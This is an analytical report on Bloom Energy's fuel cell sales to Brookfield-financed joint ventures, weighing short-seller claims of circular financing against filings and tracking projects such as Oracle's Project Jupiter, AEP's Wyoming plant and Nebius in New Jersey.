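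At the end of 2025, Bloom had stakes in three ventures. It owned 9.9% of each of two companies with "Bolt" in their names, up from 4.3% in September, and 15% of ORC HoldCo, which is outside the AI fund. Under the formula, Bloom can own 9.9% of a long project only if equity makes up about a fifth or less of the investment. So the Bolt projects are probably either short or financed mostly with debt, and either would add to Brookfield's risk.

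Bloom's risk is small. It invested $36.5 million in the ventures in 2025 and had committed another $21.7 million. It estimated its maximum loss at $45.7 million, which includes some profit it had not yet recorded. Bloom has not guaranteed the ventures' debts, and their creditors have no claim on its other assets. If a venture failed, Bloom would keep the money it had been paid for the fuel cells but could lose its stake and years of service fees.

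### When Bloom records the sale

Bloom can treat these purchases as sales because it does not control the ventures. If it did, it would have to combine their accounts with its own, and transferring fuel cells to them would produce no revenue. In its accounts, Bloom treats Brookfield and its fund as the parties in control, so it records the full price as revenue, including the part its own investment helped pay for.

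Bloom used to hold managing stakes in some of the companies that owned its fuel cells, and it recorded revenue from those fuel cells as they produced electricity. Under that method, Bloom would have recorded the $378 million sale gradually over the life of the contract. The change does not explain Bloom's growth in 2025, because Bloom had sold the last of those companies by August 2023.

Bloom's stake delays part of its profit. If Bloom owned 5% of the venture and made a gross profit of 35% on the sale, it would have to defer 5% of that profit, or $6.6 million, and record it over the machines' working lives. Bloom reports these deferrals as losses from the ventures, but they do not mean that the ventures themselves lost money. The deferrals came to $40.4 million in 2025.

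The deferrals also give a rough idea of how profitable the sales were. In the third quarter of 2025, Bloom deferred $19.6 million. If all of that quarter's sales went to the venture in which it owns 15%, its total profit on them was about $131 million, or 45% of the price, compared with a gross margin of 29% on all its business that quarter. If some went to the Bolt ventures, where its stake was smaller, the margin would be higher. The same calculation for the fourth quarter gives 24% to 37%, depending on which ventures bought the machines.

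Bloom says it made the third-quarter sales at arm's length and on prevailing market terms. The margin might be high because the customer was in a hurry, or Bloom may have calculated the deferral in some other way. A manufacturer that part-owns its buyer could overcharge it to inflate revenue, but Brookfield and its partners would bear most of the cost, so they would have good reason to refuse.

### How much the joint ventures have bought

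Bloom has to disclose its related-party revenue, meaning sales to buyers it partly owns or has influence over. The joint ventures have been by far the largest of these buyers since mid-2025.

| Period | Sales to the joint ventures | Bloom's total revenue | Joint ventures' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $288.0 million | $519.0 million | 55% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $574 million | $777.7 million | 74% |
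| Both quarters | $862 million | $1,296.7 million | 66% |

The third-quarter figure consists of $255.7 million for fuel cells and $32.3 million for installation. All of it came before the companies announced the $5 billion partnership in October, so the partnership was already producing large sales by then. By the end of the year, the ventures' purchases equaled 17% of the original $5 billion.

The fourth-quarter figure of $574 million comes from *Bloom's Big Lie*, by Daldrup, Patel and colleagues, which Hunterbrook published on July 8, 2026, while its affiliated fund was betting against Bloom's shares. Bloom's own filings support the figure. The annual report attributes about 43% of the full-year revenue of $2,024.0 million to one related party, or $860 million to $880 million allowing for rounding. Subtracting the third quarter's $288.0 million leaves $572 million to $592 million, which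 is consistent with Hunterbrook's figure. Bloom's total fourth-quarter revenue was $777.7 million, the full-year total less $1,246.3 million for the first nine months.

The filings also show that Bloom's growth depended on the ventures. Its revenue from all other customers was about $435 million in the second half of 2025, less than half of the $903 million it earned from all customers a year earlier. Interest in the fuel cells did not necessarily halve, because some users who would once have gone through another investor may have switched to Brookfield. But without the ventures' purchases, Bloom's revenue would have fallen sharply unless other investors had bought the fuel cells instead.

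Bloom also relied on a related party before Brookfield. Its Korean distributor, SK ecoplant, owned enough of Bloom to be a related party until July 2025, and related-party sales made up 38% of revenue in the third quarter of 2024. SK ecoplant had promised to buy at least 500 MW between 2022 and 2024. In December 2023, Bloom gave it more time to buy the remainder, and SK ecoplant agreed to buy another 250 MW through 2027. Hunterbrook sees a pattern in which an intermediary commits to buying fuel cells before there is enough demand from users. The Korean case shows that purchases may be delayed even when the commitment is binding.

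Bloom's product revenue reached $935.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, according to Bloom Energy (2026). The ventures' share of these newer sales now matters more than their share in 2025.

### A tax credit that ignores emissions

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, gives the owner of a fuel cell project a federal tax credit worth 30% of the project's cost if construction begins after December 31, 2025. The project qualifies regardless of its emissions, so a fuel cell running on natural gas gets the same credit as one running on hydrogen. A turbine burning natural gas gets no such credit. The rate stays at 30% through 2033, then falls to 22.5%, 15% and finally zero.

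An earlier credit of up to 50% expired for gas-fed fuel cells at the end of 2024. Bloom bought equipment that year so that later projects could still claim the credit if they enter service by the end of 2028. A project that began construction in 2025 without this equipment gets neither that credit nor the new 30% one. If construction began as soon as the ventures bought their first machines, those purchases were therefore too early for the new credit, though some may have qualified for the older one.

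If all $4 billion of AEP's Cheyenne plant qualified, the credit would be worth $1.2 billion. On $25 billion of projects, it could reach $7.5 billion. The credit would lower the cost of electricity from fuel cells by about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, from the 12 cents given in the comparison with other power sources, which assumed gas at $4 per million Btu, to 9.8 cents. That is still about 3 cents more than electricity from small turbines or engines, but the credit makes it easier for a developer to pay extra for speed.

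Brookfield's investors may not get the full value of the tax credit, because many of them, such as pension plans and sovereign wealth funds, pay little American tax and cannot easily use the credit themselves. Bloom usually sells projects to partnerships that include an investor with tax to offset, who keeps some of the benefit. The law also denies the credit to owners controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and limits how much a project can rely on suppliers with such ties. Bloom does not expect these rules to disqualify its fuel cells.

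### What $5 billion or $25 billion would buy

AEP's order gives the best available estimate of what Bloom charges a large buyer. If AEP's $2.65 billion bought only the 702 MW planned for Cheyenne, the price was $3,775 per kilowatt. But AEP's 2024 agreement with Bloom covered up to 1,000 MW, and AEP ordered only 100 MW of that at the time. If the $2.65 billion paid for the other 900 MW, the price was $2,944 per kilowatt. Neither price includes the rest of the plant.

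| What the money pays for | Price per kilowatt | Capacity for $5 billion | Capacity for $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells, if AEP ordered 900 MW | $2,944 | 1.7 GW | 8.5 GW |
| Fuel cells, if AEP ordered 702 MW | $3,775 | 1.3 GW | 6.6 GW |
| A complete plant like Cheyenne | $5,700 | 0.9 GW | 4.4 GW |

The last row is probably closest to what Brookfield would get, because Brookfield is financing whole projects. But Cheyenne may be unusually expensive if its $4 billion includes carbon capture equipment.

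An investor can work out how much to charge for the fuel cells each year from their price, the tax credit, the return it wants (r) and the length of the contract in years (n):

yearly payment = price × (1 − 30%) × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The credit reduces the investor's cost from $3,775 per kilowatt to about $2,643. To earn 8% a year over 20 years, the investor needs $269 per kilowatt each year, compared with $384 without the credit. If the machines run at 90% of capacity, $269 is about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The user must also pay for gas, service and the rest of the plant.

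| Length of contract | Yearly payment per kilowatt for an 8% return | Yearly payment per kilowatt for a 12% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $662 | $733 |
| 10 years | $394 | $468 |
| 15 years | $309 | $388 |
| 20 years | $269 | $354 |

These payments are calculated as if the investor uses the credit immediately and the fuel cells are worth nothing when the contract ends. If the investor expects to find another user afterward, it can charge less, but it risks finding no one who wants the aging machines. That risk is greatest for projects shorter than five years, which the Brookfield framework allows.

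Even so, a short contract can make sense for the user. By the earlier estimate, an unpowered data center loses about $2,750 per kilowatt each quarter in idle equipment costs, and one idle month costs more than a full year's payment on a five-year contract.

The return investors demand also affects Bloom. If they wanted 12% instead of 8% and the user would still pay only $269 a year, Bloom would have to cut its price from $3,775 to about $2,870. If its gross margin at the higher price was 35%, its average for products in 2025, the cut would eliminate about two-thirds of its gross profit on the sale. Bloom acknowledges in its quarterly report that higher interest rates can reduce its margins in this way.

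### Whether the financing is circular

Daldrup and colleagues argue that Bloom's growth shows Brookfield's willingness to finance production, not widespread customer adoption of the fuel cells. They call Bloom's record quarters largely circular financing and say Bloom appears to have recorded revenue well before the machines went into use.

Bloom did little circular financing of the kind in which a seller gives a buyer money to purchase its products. Its $36.5 million investment in the ventures in 2025 equaled about 4% of what they bought from it. At the end of September 2025, the ventures owed Bloom $38.5 million in bills, and Bloom had not yet billed another $88.2 million of related-party revenue. The ventures had therefore already paid in cash about $161 million of the $288 million, more than six times what Bloom had put into them.

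Hunterbrook's broader argument, that a financier can buy fuel cells before anyone needs the power, is harder to dismiss. A property developer can likewise build offices without tenants. Such purchases raise the manufacturer's sales, but sales fall again if the financier cannot find users. Brookfield has $25 billion to offer and exclusivity over some projects, so its optimism could affect Bloom's revenue for years before a shortage of users became obvious.

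At least one large user was behind Bloom's 2025 sales. In its annual report, Bloom attributes much of the growth in product profit to "a major hyperscaler project" that went through the joint venture with Brookfield. The hyperscaler was almost certainly Oracle. In October 2025, Bloom agreed to give Oracle a warrant, the right to buy about 3.5 million Bloom shares at $113.28 each, and in its accounts Bloom describes Oracle as the "customer's customer". Bloom valued the warrant at $55.9 million at the end of the year and is deducting that from revenue as it completes Oracle's orders. The warrant is effectively a discount in shares, so Bloom gave Oracle an incentive, but a small one compared with $862 million of sales.

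Contracts with Brookfield on both sides are weaker evidence of real demand. Hunterbrook identifies Radiant, a cloud company Brookfield set up, as the intended main tenant of an AI data center Brookfield has not yet built. Radiant had not publicly named a chief executive or disclosed any customers by July 2026. If a Brookfield venture bought fuel cells to sell power to Radiant, the payments would move between Brookfield companies until Radiant found outside customers.

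Bloom responded the day after the article appeared. Bloom Energy's *Form 8-K* (2026) "categorically rejects" Hunterbrook's claims about its results and accounting as "false and misleading", and says the company stands behind its audited accounts. The filing refers investors to Bloom's annual and quarterly reports but doesn't dispute any particular figure. Those reports match Hunterbrook's numbers for the ventures' purchases, so the disagreement is over how to interpret them.

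Part of that disagreement comes from how Bloom uses the word "customer". In its annual report, Bloom applies it to any party that buys an Energy Server directly, including financiers and distributors, which matches what Edwards, the finance chief, said on the July 2026 call. Hunterbrook quotes a footnote in which Bloom says a customer "may be a project-finance affiliate rather than the ultimate end user". This usage is ordinary in project finance, and Bloom discloses it, but it means readers cannot tell from Bloom's customer figures how many companies have chosen to run on its fuel cells.

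The 2025 purchases look mostly like ordinary project finance for one very large user. They are poor evidence of broad demand because Bloom depended heavily on one financier and probably one hyperscaler.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The ventures' contracts with users would be the most useful evidence of whether demand is circular. In ordinary project finance, an unrelated company with good credit signs a contract long enough for its payments to cover most of the project's cost, and owes a large sum if it leaves early. The charge of circular demand largely fails if the ventures have such contracts for most of the machines they have bought, but it is much stronger if many machines have no user, or a user that Brookfield owns.

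It would also help to compare the megawatts Bloom has sold to the ventures with the megawatts running. Fuel cells sold in 2025 should be producing electricity by the end of 2026, unless they are waiting for a building or a gas connection. A large and growing gap would suggest that the ventures were buying ahead of demand. Bloom's installation revenue from the ventures shows that work had begun at some sites by September 2025, but not how much capacity was running.

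The ventures' unpaid balances with Bloom are easier to track. If those balances grew much faster than the ventures' purchases, the ventures might be struggling to raise money or waiting for users. Loans from banks with no stake in Bloom or Brookfield would be encouraging, since a lender would normally examine the user's contract before committing money.

Purchases through other financiers would also show that demand for Bloom's fuel cells does not depend on Brookfield's financing. Bloom has worked with other financiers, such as Industrial Development Funding, and describes AEP as both a sales channel and a financing partner. AEP's order is useful evidence because AEP is independent of Brookfield and has a 20-year contract with Google for the Cheyenne plant's power. Bloom expects to need more financiers because the data centers it hopes to supply are so large.

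### A $20 billion backlog and $493 million of obligations

Bloom also counts roughly $20 billion of future sales as backlog. Auditors do not check this figure, and customers are not bound to pay all of it. The closest equivalent in the accounts is remaining performance obligations, the revenue customers have already committed to in signed contracts. Hunterbrook found that these came to $492.6 million on March 31, 2026, about 2.5% of the backlog. Hunterbrook also examined ten other companies, including GE Vernova and Oracle, and none had a backlog more than about twice its obligations.

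Much of the gap comes from what Bloom leaves out of the smaller figure. Accounting rules let it exclude contracts it originally expected to complete within a year. It can also exclude work it bills for as it goes, which probably covers most of its maintenance. At the end of 2025, the obligations included only $25.0 million for service, although Bloom had earned $228.3 million from service that year. At that rate, 15 years of maintaining the existing machines would bring in $3.4 billion, nearly all of it missing from the obligations.

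The obligations have also been a poor predictor of Bloom's revenue in the following quarter. They totaled $104.4 million at the end of September 2025, and Bloom's revenue the next quarter was $777.7 million. In March 2026 they totaled $492.6 million, and revenue the next quarter was more than twice that. Either Bloom had signed orders that it did not have to include, or buyers placed orders and received the machines within the same quarter. A joint venture with money ready could easily buy that quickly.

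Oracle's warrant suggests that the missing orders were large. Bloom deducted the warrant's value in proportion to the work it completed under Oracle's signed orders. By the end of 2025, it had deducted $15.9 million of the $55.9 million total, which implies that about 28% of the work was done. If even half of the ventures' 2025 purchases were for Oracle, roughly $1.1 billion of signed work remained, more than twice the obligations Bloom reported for all its customers.

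It is less clear why Bloom's total obligations in March 2026 were less than a fifth of the $2.65 billion purchase that AEP had committed to in January. Bloom may have expected to deliver the fuel cells within a year, well before the plant was complete. Or AEP may have been able to cancel much of the order cheaply, in which case the accounting rules would not count that part as a firm commitment. According to Hunterbrook, the hyperscaler behind the project could leave by paying AEP's costs to date plus roughly 10%. That payment would protect AEP, but Bloom could still lose sales of fuel cells it had not yet delivered. The Google contract later made the project more secure than the March figure suggested.

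Hunterbrook says Bloom's backlog includes future service revenue that customers are not obliged to pay and tax credits that the government has not yet granted. Bloom can reasonably expect the service revenue because it maintains all of its installed machines, but a customer who shuts down a data center will stop paying for service. The comparison with other companies is also partly unfair, because manufacturers with longer contracts cannot leave as many of them out of their reported obligations, although those contracts do commit customers more firmly.

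Buyers had paid Bloom little in advance by the end of 2025. Customer deposits and deferred revenue totaled $144 million, half as much as a year earlier and less than 1% of the $20 billion backlog. Bloom attributed the decline partly to more projects without large upfront bills. Smaller upfront bills make the fuel cells easier to finance, but they also mean many buyers would lose little of their own money if they canceled before delivery.

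## Which projects have been ordered and built

In October 2025, Brookfield and Bloom said they would announce an AI data center site in Europe by the end of the year. They don't appear to have ever named the site, and they have not published its location, size, customer or opening date. Daldrup and colleagues looked for an announcement in July 2026 and found nothing specific enough to count, and Brookfield did not answer their questions. Developers often keep a site secret until they control the land, so the project may still exist, but there is no public sign that anyone has ordered fuel cells for it.

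If Brookfield builds the site, the main tenant will probably be Radiant, Brookfield's own cloud company. Brookfield launched Radiant in its present form in February 2026 by merging an in-house venture with Ori Industries, a London startup. A Brookfield managing director is the executive chair, and Ori's founder is the president. According to trade press reports that Daldrup and colleagues cite, Radiant will get first choice of the computing space at the AI fund's new sites. Brookfield can therefore start building without waiting for an outside tenant. Bloom could get orders sooner as a result, though Radiant would still need outside customers.

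Brookfield's joint ventures with Bloom have kept buying fuel cells. In the first quarter of 2026, about half of Bloom's revenue, $373 million, came from related parties, nearly all of them these ventures. Adding the $862 million from the second half of 2025 brings related-party revenue over the three quarters to more than $1.2 billion, enough to buy roughly 330 to 420 MW at the two prices that AEP's order implies. Neither company has said where the fuel cells are, though many probably went to Oracle.

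### Oracle's 2.8 GW framework

In April 2026, Bloom Energy announced that Oracle "intends to procure up to 2.8 gigawatts" of fuel cells under a master services agreement. Oracle had contracted for 1.2 GW of this but not the other 1.6 GW. Bloom said it was already deploying the contracted fuel cells at Oracle projects in the United States and would continue into 2027. Bloom has described only one Oracle site as finished, the one in Utah that it supplied in 55 days. That site's capacity is not public.

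Two weeks later, Oracle announced that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom's fuel cells would power Project Jupiter, an AI data center campus in southern New Mexico. Jupiter falls under the same framework, so the two announcements overlap almost entirely. If Oracle installed the full 2.45 GW there and stayed within 2.8 GW overall, only 350 MW would be left for all its other sites, and most of the contracted machines would have to go to Jupiter:

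smallest contracted amount for Jupiter = 1,200 − (2,800 − 2,450) = 850 MW

But construction of Jupiter's fuel cell plant had not started by mid-October 2026, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). Unless Oracle ends up using much less than 2.45 GW at Jupiter or enlarges the framework, about 70% of the fuel cells it has contracted for are meant for a site that cannot yet take them.

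Oracle has not said who will own Jupiter's fuel cells. Brookfield is a plausible candidate because its venture with Bloom financed a large project in 2025 for a hyperscaler that was almost certainly Oracle. But no public document links Brookfield's money to Jupiter.

### Project Jupiter

Jupiter is in Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, near the Texas border. Oracle will be the tenant and OpenAI will use the computers. The developers, Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

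Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the computers will draw 1,750 MW by the end of 2028, less than the fuel cells' nameplate capacity of 2.45 GW. If the fuel cells delivered 84% of that capacity, as the median California project did, they would supply about 2,060 MW. That would be 18% more than the computers need, enough to also run cooling and other equipment in an efficient data center, but with little in reserve.

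The developers first planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators. Oracle presented the change to fuel cells as a response to community priorities and a commitment to innovation. Before the change, according to ConstructConnect, New Mexico's State Land Office had denied five applications related to the project, and federal staff had objected to the gas pipeline. The developers withdrew their permit applications for the turbines on April 27, the day Oracle announced the fuel cells. The fuel cells may make an air permit easier to get, but they need the same pipeline.

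Oracle argues the project will benefit the county. It has promised to pay all of Jupiter's energy costs so that residents' electricity rates do not rise. The project's commitments include $360 million for schools, infrastructure and local services, and $50 million for water systems. Oracle expects the project to create 4,000 construction jobs and 1,500 permanent ones.

### The air permit

Jupiter needs an air permit, despite Sridhar's general claim that Bloom's machines don't need one. Oracle cannot install the fuel cells until New Mexico's Environment Department grants the permit.

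The department decided in early July to hold a public hearing. *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (Bowling, 2026) attributes the decision to high public interest and complaints about the use of residents' names. Local news outlets had reported that Oracle's canvassers collected people's details and submitted supportive comments in their names, even for some who opposed data centers. A department spokesperson told Hunterbrook that the state might pursue civil or criminal charges. Oracle denied wrongdoing.

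The hearing was to begin on October 19, but New Energy Economy, a Santa Fe environmental group, went to the state Supreme Court first. It argued that the hearing officer had rushed the schedule and refused requests for evidence, which it called a "trial by ambush", according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court*. The court paused the proceedings in late August. The developers warned that a long pause could make the department's November 23 decision deadline "impossible to meet", News From The States reported, but the justices refused their request to let part of the process continue. In mid-September the court rejected two challenges to the project and let permitting resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

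By then the schedule was very tight. At the end of October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether it was realistic. A week later, the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (Gentin, 2026) notes that the developers had never asked for more time before and that the finished buildings still had no power. The request made a decision by November 23 very unlikely.

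Project Jupiter's emissions are in dispute. In July, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) put projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's total. In October, *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions* (Willis, 2026) put the potential total at 8.8 million tons. Both figures are plausible. At the lifetime average efficiency Bloom gives, 2.45 GW of fuel cells running at full output all year would emit 8.8 million US tons of carbon dioxide. If all the stacks were about to be replaced, the total would be 9.9 million.

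The New Mexico Environmental Law Center is suing to stop the project. Kacey Hovden, a lawyer there, told Hunterbrook that the permit application "wildly underestimated" emissions. State staff also had concerns, noting that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).

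On October 16, the developers proposed a revised design that would lower the plant's permitted emissions by about 35%, including a cut of more than 3 million tons a year in greenhouse gases. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* describes the revision as a response to the department's questions and public comments. More efficient fuel cells can't explain a cut this large, because their average lifetime efficiency would have to rise from 48.8% to 75% (higher heating value), far above anything Bloom advertises. The plant could instead generate less power, but a proportional cut would reduce it to about 1.6 GW, which is less than Epoch AI expects the computers alone to use. At least part of the cut is probably due to the original application allowing for more emissions than the plant would ever have produced.

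Oracle also plans to buy renewable energy, but Willis points out that it may not directly power Jupiter. In that case, it would offset the campus's emissions on paper but not reduce pollution in Doña Ana County.

### The gas pipeline

Jupiter also has no gas supply yet. Transwestern's $60 million Green Chile pipeline would run 17.8 miles from an existing line to the campus. It could deliver up to 400,000 million Btu of gas a day, according to the *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines. At the lifetime average efficiency, running all 2.45 GW at full output would take about 411,000 million Btu a day, slightly more than the pipeline could deliver.

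Transwestern applied in January 2026 under a fast-track procedure. FERC's staff objected in April because the application lacked a finding from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern did not supply one by the May 13 deadline, so it now needs a full, case-specific approval. FERC scheduled an environmental assessment for September 4 and gave other federal agencies until December 3 to make their own decisions.

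The pipeline also lacks permission to cross state trust land. In May, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved about 16 miles of the route after an accelerated 14-day review, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *BLM approves Green Chile gas pipeline for New Mexico data center*. Part of the remaining stretch, which is less than two miles long, crosses the trust land, and the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March and again in July. She wrote that the pipeline would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and objected to its effects on water and the climate. Her term ends at the end of the year, and her successor could decide differently.

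In August, Transwestern delayed the start of pipeline service from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027. Oracle responded that Jupiter "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Three months earlier, it had told FERC that "time is of the essence" and that a delay would put the project's wider goals at risk. Even the new date looks optimistic, because if the last federal decisions come in early December, Transwestern will have about two months to build nearly 18 miles of pipeline, and it still needs a route across or around the state's land.

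### Lawsuits and the county's bonds

The Environmental Law Center has filed two lawsuits on behalf of local activists. They claim that officials approved the data center before completing key assessments of its effects on the environment, water and the community, according to Osipov. The group still has the same concerns after the change from turbines to fuel cells. The New Mexico Foundation for Open Government has also sued, over emails related to Oracle. Manuel Sanchez, who chairs the county commission, told Hunterbrook that no past issue had caused as much public outcry.

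The county approved industrial revenue bonds for Jupiter, which give the developers a large property tax break in return for commitments that include generating the campus's own power. On October 27, the commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize a formal notice that a proposed connection to the utility El Paso Electric might breach the bond agreements (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*). Oracle had already tried to reassure residents about the grid. *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan* (Robin, 2026) describes the only connection as a small substation for offices, for testing equipment before it enters service, and for limited backup. A connection of that size could not run the computers, so it would not make up for the missing pipeline, and the dispute mainly threatens the project's tax treatment.

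### When Jupiter might get power

Cleanview expects the first buildings to come online around mid-2027. In May, the research firm SemiAnalysis moved its main forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029 because of the pipeline. Hovden estimates the early to mid-2030s and thinks Oracle may never finish the project.

The 2029 forecast is the most useful of these for planning, though SemiAnalysis made it before Transwestern set its new date. Part of the campus could have power by the end of 2027 if the permit and the gas both arrived in the first half of that year and Bloom worked as fast as it says it has in New Jersey. Mid-2027 now looks unrealistic because the fuel cell plant can't be built without a permit, and it has none.

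Sridhar told investors in October that Bloom would never be the bottleneck in opening a customer's data center, as 董 reported. That has been true so far at Jupiter, where nobody is waiting for Bloom to make the fuel cells. But when the buyer gets electricity also depends on a pipeline, an air permit and several court cases.

### AEP's order for Wyoming

The utility AEP owns the fuel cells it has bought, and Brookfield is not known to have financed any of them. AEP agreed in late 2024 to buy up to 1 GW and bought the first 100 MW immediately, intending to supply data centers in Ohio. It signed two customer contracts, which total only 98 MW. In May 2025, Ohio repealed the law that allowed such contracts, which left the existing two in place but ruled out new ones. An opponent has challenged the approval of the two contracts in the Ohio Supreme Court.

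In January 2026, AEP still bought more fuel cells for $2.65 billion. The purchase appears to be for the campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, where AEP now plans 702 MW with carbon capture. AEP told investors in February that the plant would be in service by the end of 2028, but in May it changed this to "no later than 2030". Daldrup and colleagues interpret the change as a delay of up to two years, although a plant finished in 2028 would also meet the later deadline.

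The customer had not yet been named, and it could still get out of the deal. AEP's finance chief said in May that certain conditions for the sale of the electricity had to be met by the end of June. If they weren't, the customer would have six months to find another location for the fuel cells anywhere in the United States. If it couldn't, AEP could require it to pay about 110% of what AEP had spent, or about $2.9 billion on the full $2.65 billion.

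The project appeared to be in doubt in June. The campus's developer, Crusoe, reportedly had to leave after the likely customer, said to be Google, raised concerns about costs and delays. When Hunterbrook asked whether AEP would take delivery or have its customer pay, AEP pointed to its earlier public statements. Sridhar had already told analysts that the machines were "not perishable" and that Bloom could redeploy them. The equipment can be moved, but a second site would need its own gas connection and permits.

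Google's 20-year contract, which AEP announced in October, resolved most of these doubts. The reported date for full capacity is again the end of 2028. AEP has not said whether Google keeps any right to withdraw. In the spring, AEP's chief executive described the work on site as "a little bit of earthwork", and the plant is not yet producing power.

AEP's original agreement with Bloom had 900 MW remaining. If the $2.65 billion paid for all of it, AEP would have nearly 200 MW left after Cheyenne. It has not announced a site for that capacity.

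### Nebius in New Jersey

On May 20, 2026, Bloom and Nebius, an AI cloud company, announced a 328 MW project that they expected to be operating by the end of the year. Daldrup and colleagues traced it to Vineland, New Jersey, and concluded that Nebius is buying the electricity, not the fuel cells. The owner of the fuel cells is undisclosed. Daldrup and colleagues suggest that it could be one of Brookfield's ventures, which would fit how those ventures work, but they offer no direct evidence.

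Using satellite images, they estimated that Vineland had 30 to 39.6 MW installed by early July, or 9% to 12% of the total. But they counted 96 cabinets at the site and put the output of each at 25 to 44 kilowatts, which would come to only 2 to 4 MW. They were probably counting complete 325-kilowatt Energy Servers, since 96 of those would come to 31 MW.

Bloom's account is more positive. Sridhar said in October that the first power was ready, but he did not say how many megawatts that was or whether Nebius was using them. To finish on time, Bloom would have to install nearly 300 MW between July and December. At $3,775 per kilowatt, that capacity would cost slightly more than Bloom's entire product revenue for the third quarter. The project can be fully operating by the end of 2026 only if Bloom has given Nebius priority over most other customers.

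### Smaller and less certain projects

CoreWeave, another AI cloud company, was due to start using Bloom's fuel cells in Volo, Illinois, in the third quarter of 2025. Hunterbrook could not confirm that they were running, but estimated that 1.6 to 2.8 MW had been installed at a 14 MW building. Bloom has never said how much it planned to supply there, so the low estimate may not mean the project is late.

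Equinix has the largest group of data center fuel cells that outsiders can verify. In February 2025, Bloom said it had about 75 MW operating at 19 Equinix sites and another 30 MW under construction. Bloom's commercial chief describes them as supplementing the grid. The Equinix installations show that data centers will use Bloom's fuel cells over many years, but not that fuel cells can power a large campus alone, as Oracle intends them to do at Jupiter.

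Other possible projects are at an earlier stage, with no known orders yet. In June, Texas regulators approved an air permit for 248 MW of generation at a data center in Pawnee, and the application included Bloom's equipment. The US Army has conditionally awarded long leases to Indelible, a Bloom partner, to build and run power plants on Army bases.

### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

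The named projects add up to about 4 GW announced and 2.4 GW contracted, counting Jupiter only as part of Oracle's total. Far less capacity is confirmed to be operating. Equinix accounts for 75 MW, most of the publicly disclosed operating capacity, and the Utah site and the first part of Nebius's supply add unknown amounts.

Bloom has sold much more than this. Its product revenue was about $2.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough for 700 to 900 MW of fuel cells at the prices AEP's order implies. Most of them went to places that Bloom has not named. Some are probably running at sites that Oracle prefers to keep private, and others may be waiting for buildings, gas or permits. The public record doesn't show how many are in each group, so it isn't clear whether financiers are buying well ahead of demand, as Hunterbrook charges.

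| Project | Owner of the fuel cells | Announced, MW | Contracted, MW | Operating, MW | Brookfield's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookfield's European site | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None known | None known | Intended |
| Oracle, all sites | Probably a Brookfield venture for some | Up to 2,800 | 1,200 | Utah site, size not disclosed | Probably in some |
| Project Jupiter (included in Oracle's total) | Not disclosed | Up to 2,450 | Not disclosed | 0 | Not known |
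| AEP in Wyoming, for Google | AEP | 702 | 702 | 0 | None known |
| AEP in Ohio | AEP | 98 | 98 | Not disclosed | None known |
| Nebius, New Jersey | Not disclosed | 328 | 328 | First power ready, amount not disclosed | Possible but unconfirmed |
| CoreWeave, Illinois | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not confirmed; about 2 installed | Not known |
| Equinix, 19 or more sites | Not disclosed | About 105 | About 105 | About 75 in February 2025 | None known |

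## Whether Bloom can make enough fuel cells

Bloom prints its cells in Fremont, California, and assembles them into Energy Servers in Newark, Delaware. Utility Dive's *Increasing capacity to meet demand* reports that the company expected to double its capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. In April 2026, Bloom told investors that its sites could support 5 GW a year with more investment. Factory space is unlikely to limit production, but the supply of scandium might. The cells need this metal, and few companies produce it, most of them in China.

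### Expanding from 1 GW a year

Outside suppliers make at least some of the electrolytes, which are ceramic plates about ten centimeters square. Bloom prints the electrodes onto the plates in Fremont, then assembles the cells into stacks, columns and complete machines in Newark. It designed the Newark factory to be copied exactly elsewhere, and has another 25 acres at the Newark site for expansion. Bloom also assembles machines in South Korea with SK ecoplant.

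董 reported in October that Bloom's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $231 million, four times the total for 2025, and that most of it went on expanding Fremont and Newark. If that money paid for all of the second gigawatt of yearly capacity, another three gigawatts would cost roughly $700 million. Bloom can afford this, since its product revenue was $1.07 billion in the third quarter alone. StatementDog's *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) records that Bloom gave no spending forecast in July but said that expansion pays for itself within months. That is plausible if customers want the extra fuel cells, because at $3,775 per kilowatt and a 35% gross margin, a gigawatt of sales brings in $1.3 billion of gross profit. However, Edwards, the finance chief, warned in October that start-up costs would reduce the gross margin in 2027.

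Bloom probably didn't need all of its new capacity in 2026. It forecast revenue of $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion for the year. If products made up 86% of that, as they did in the third quarter, Bloom would sell roughly 1.0 to 1.3 GW at the two prices that AEP's order implies. The factories also have to make replacements for worn-out cells, which the investment bank TD Cowen estimated at about 300 MW a year.

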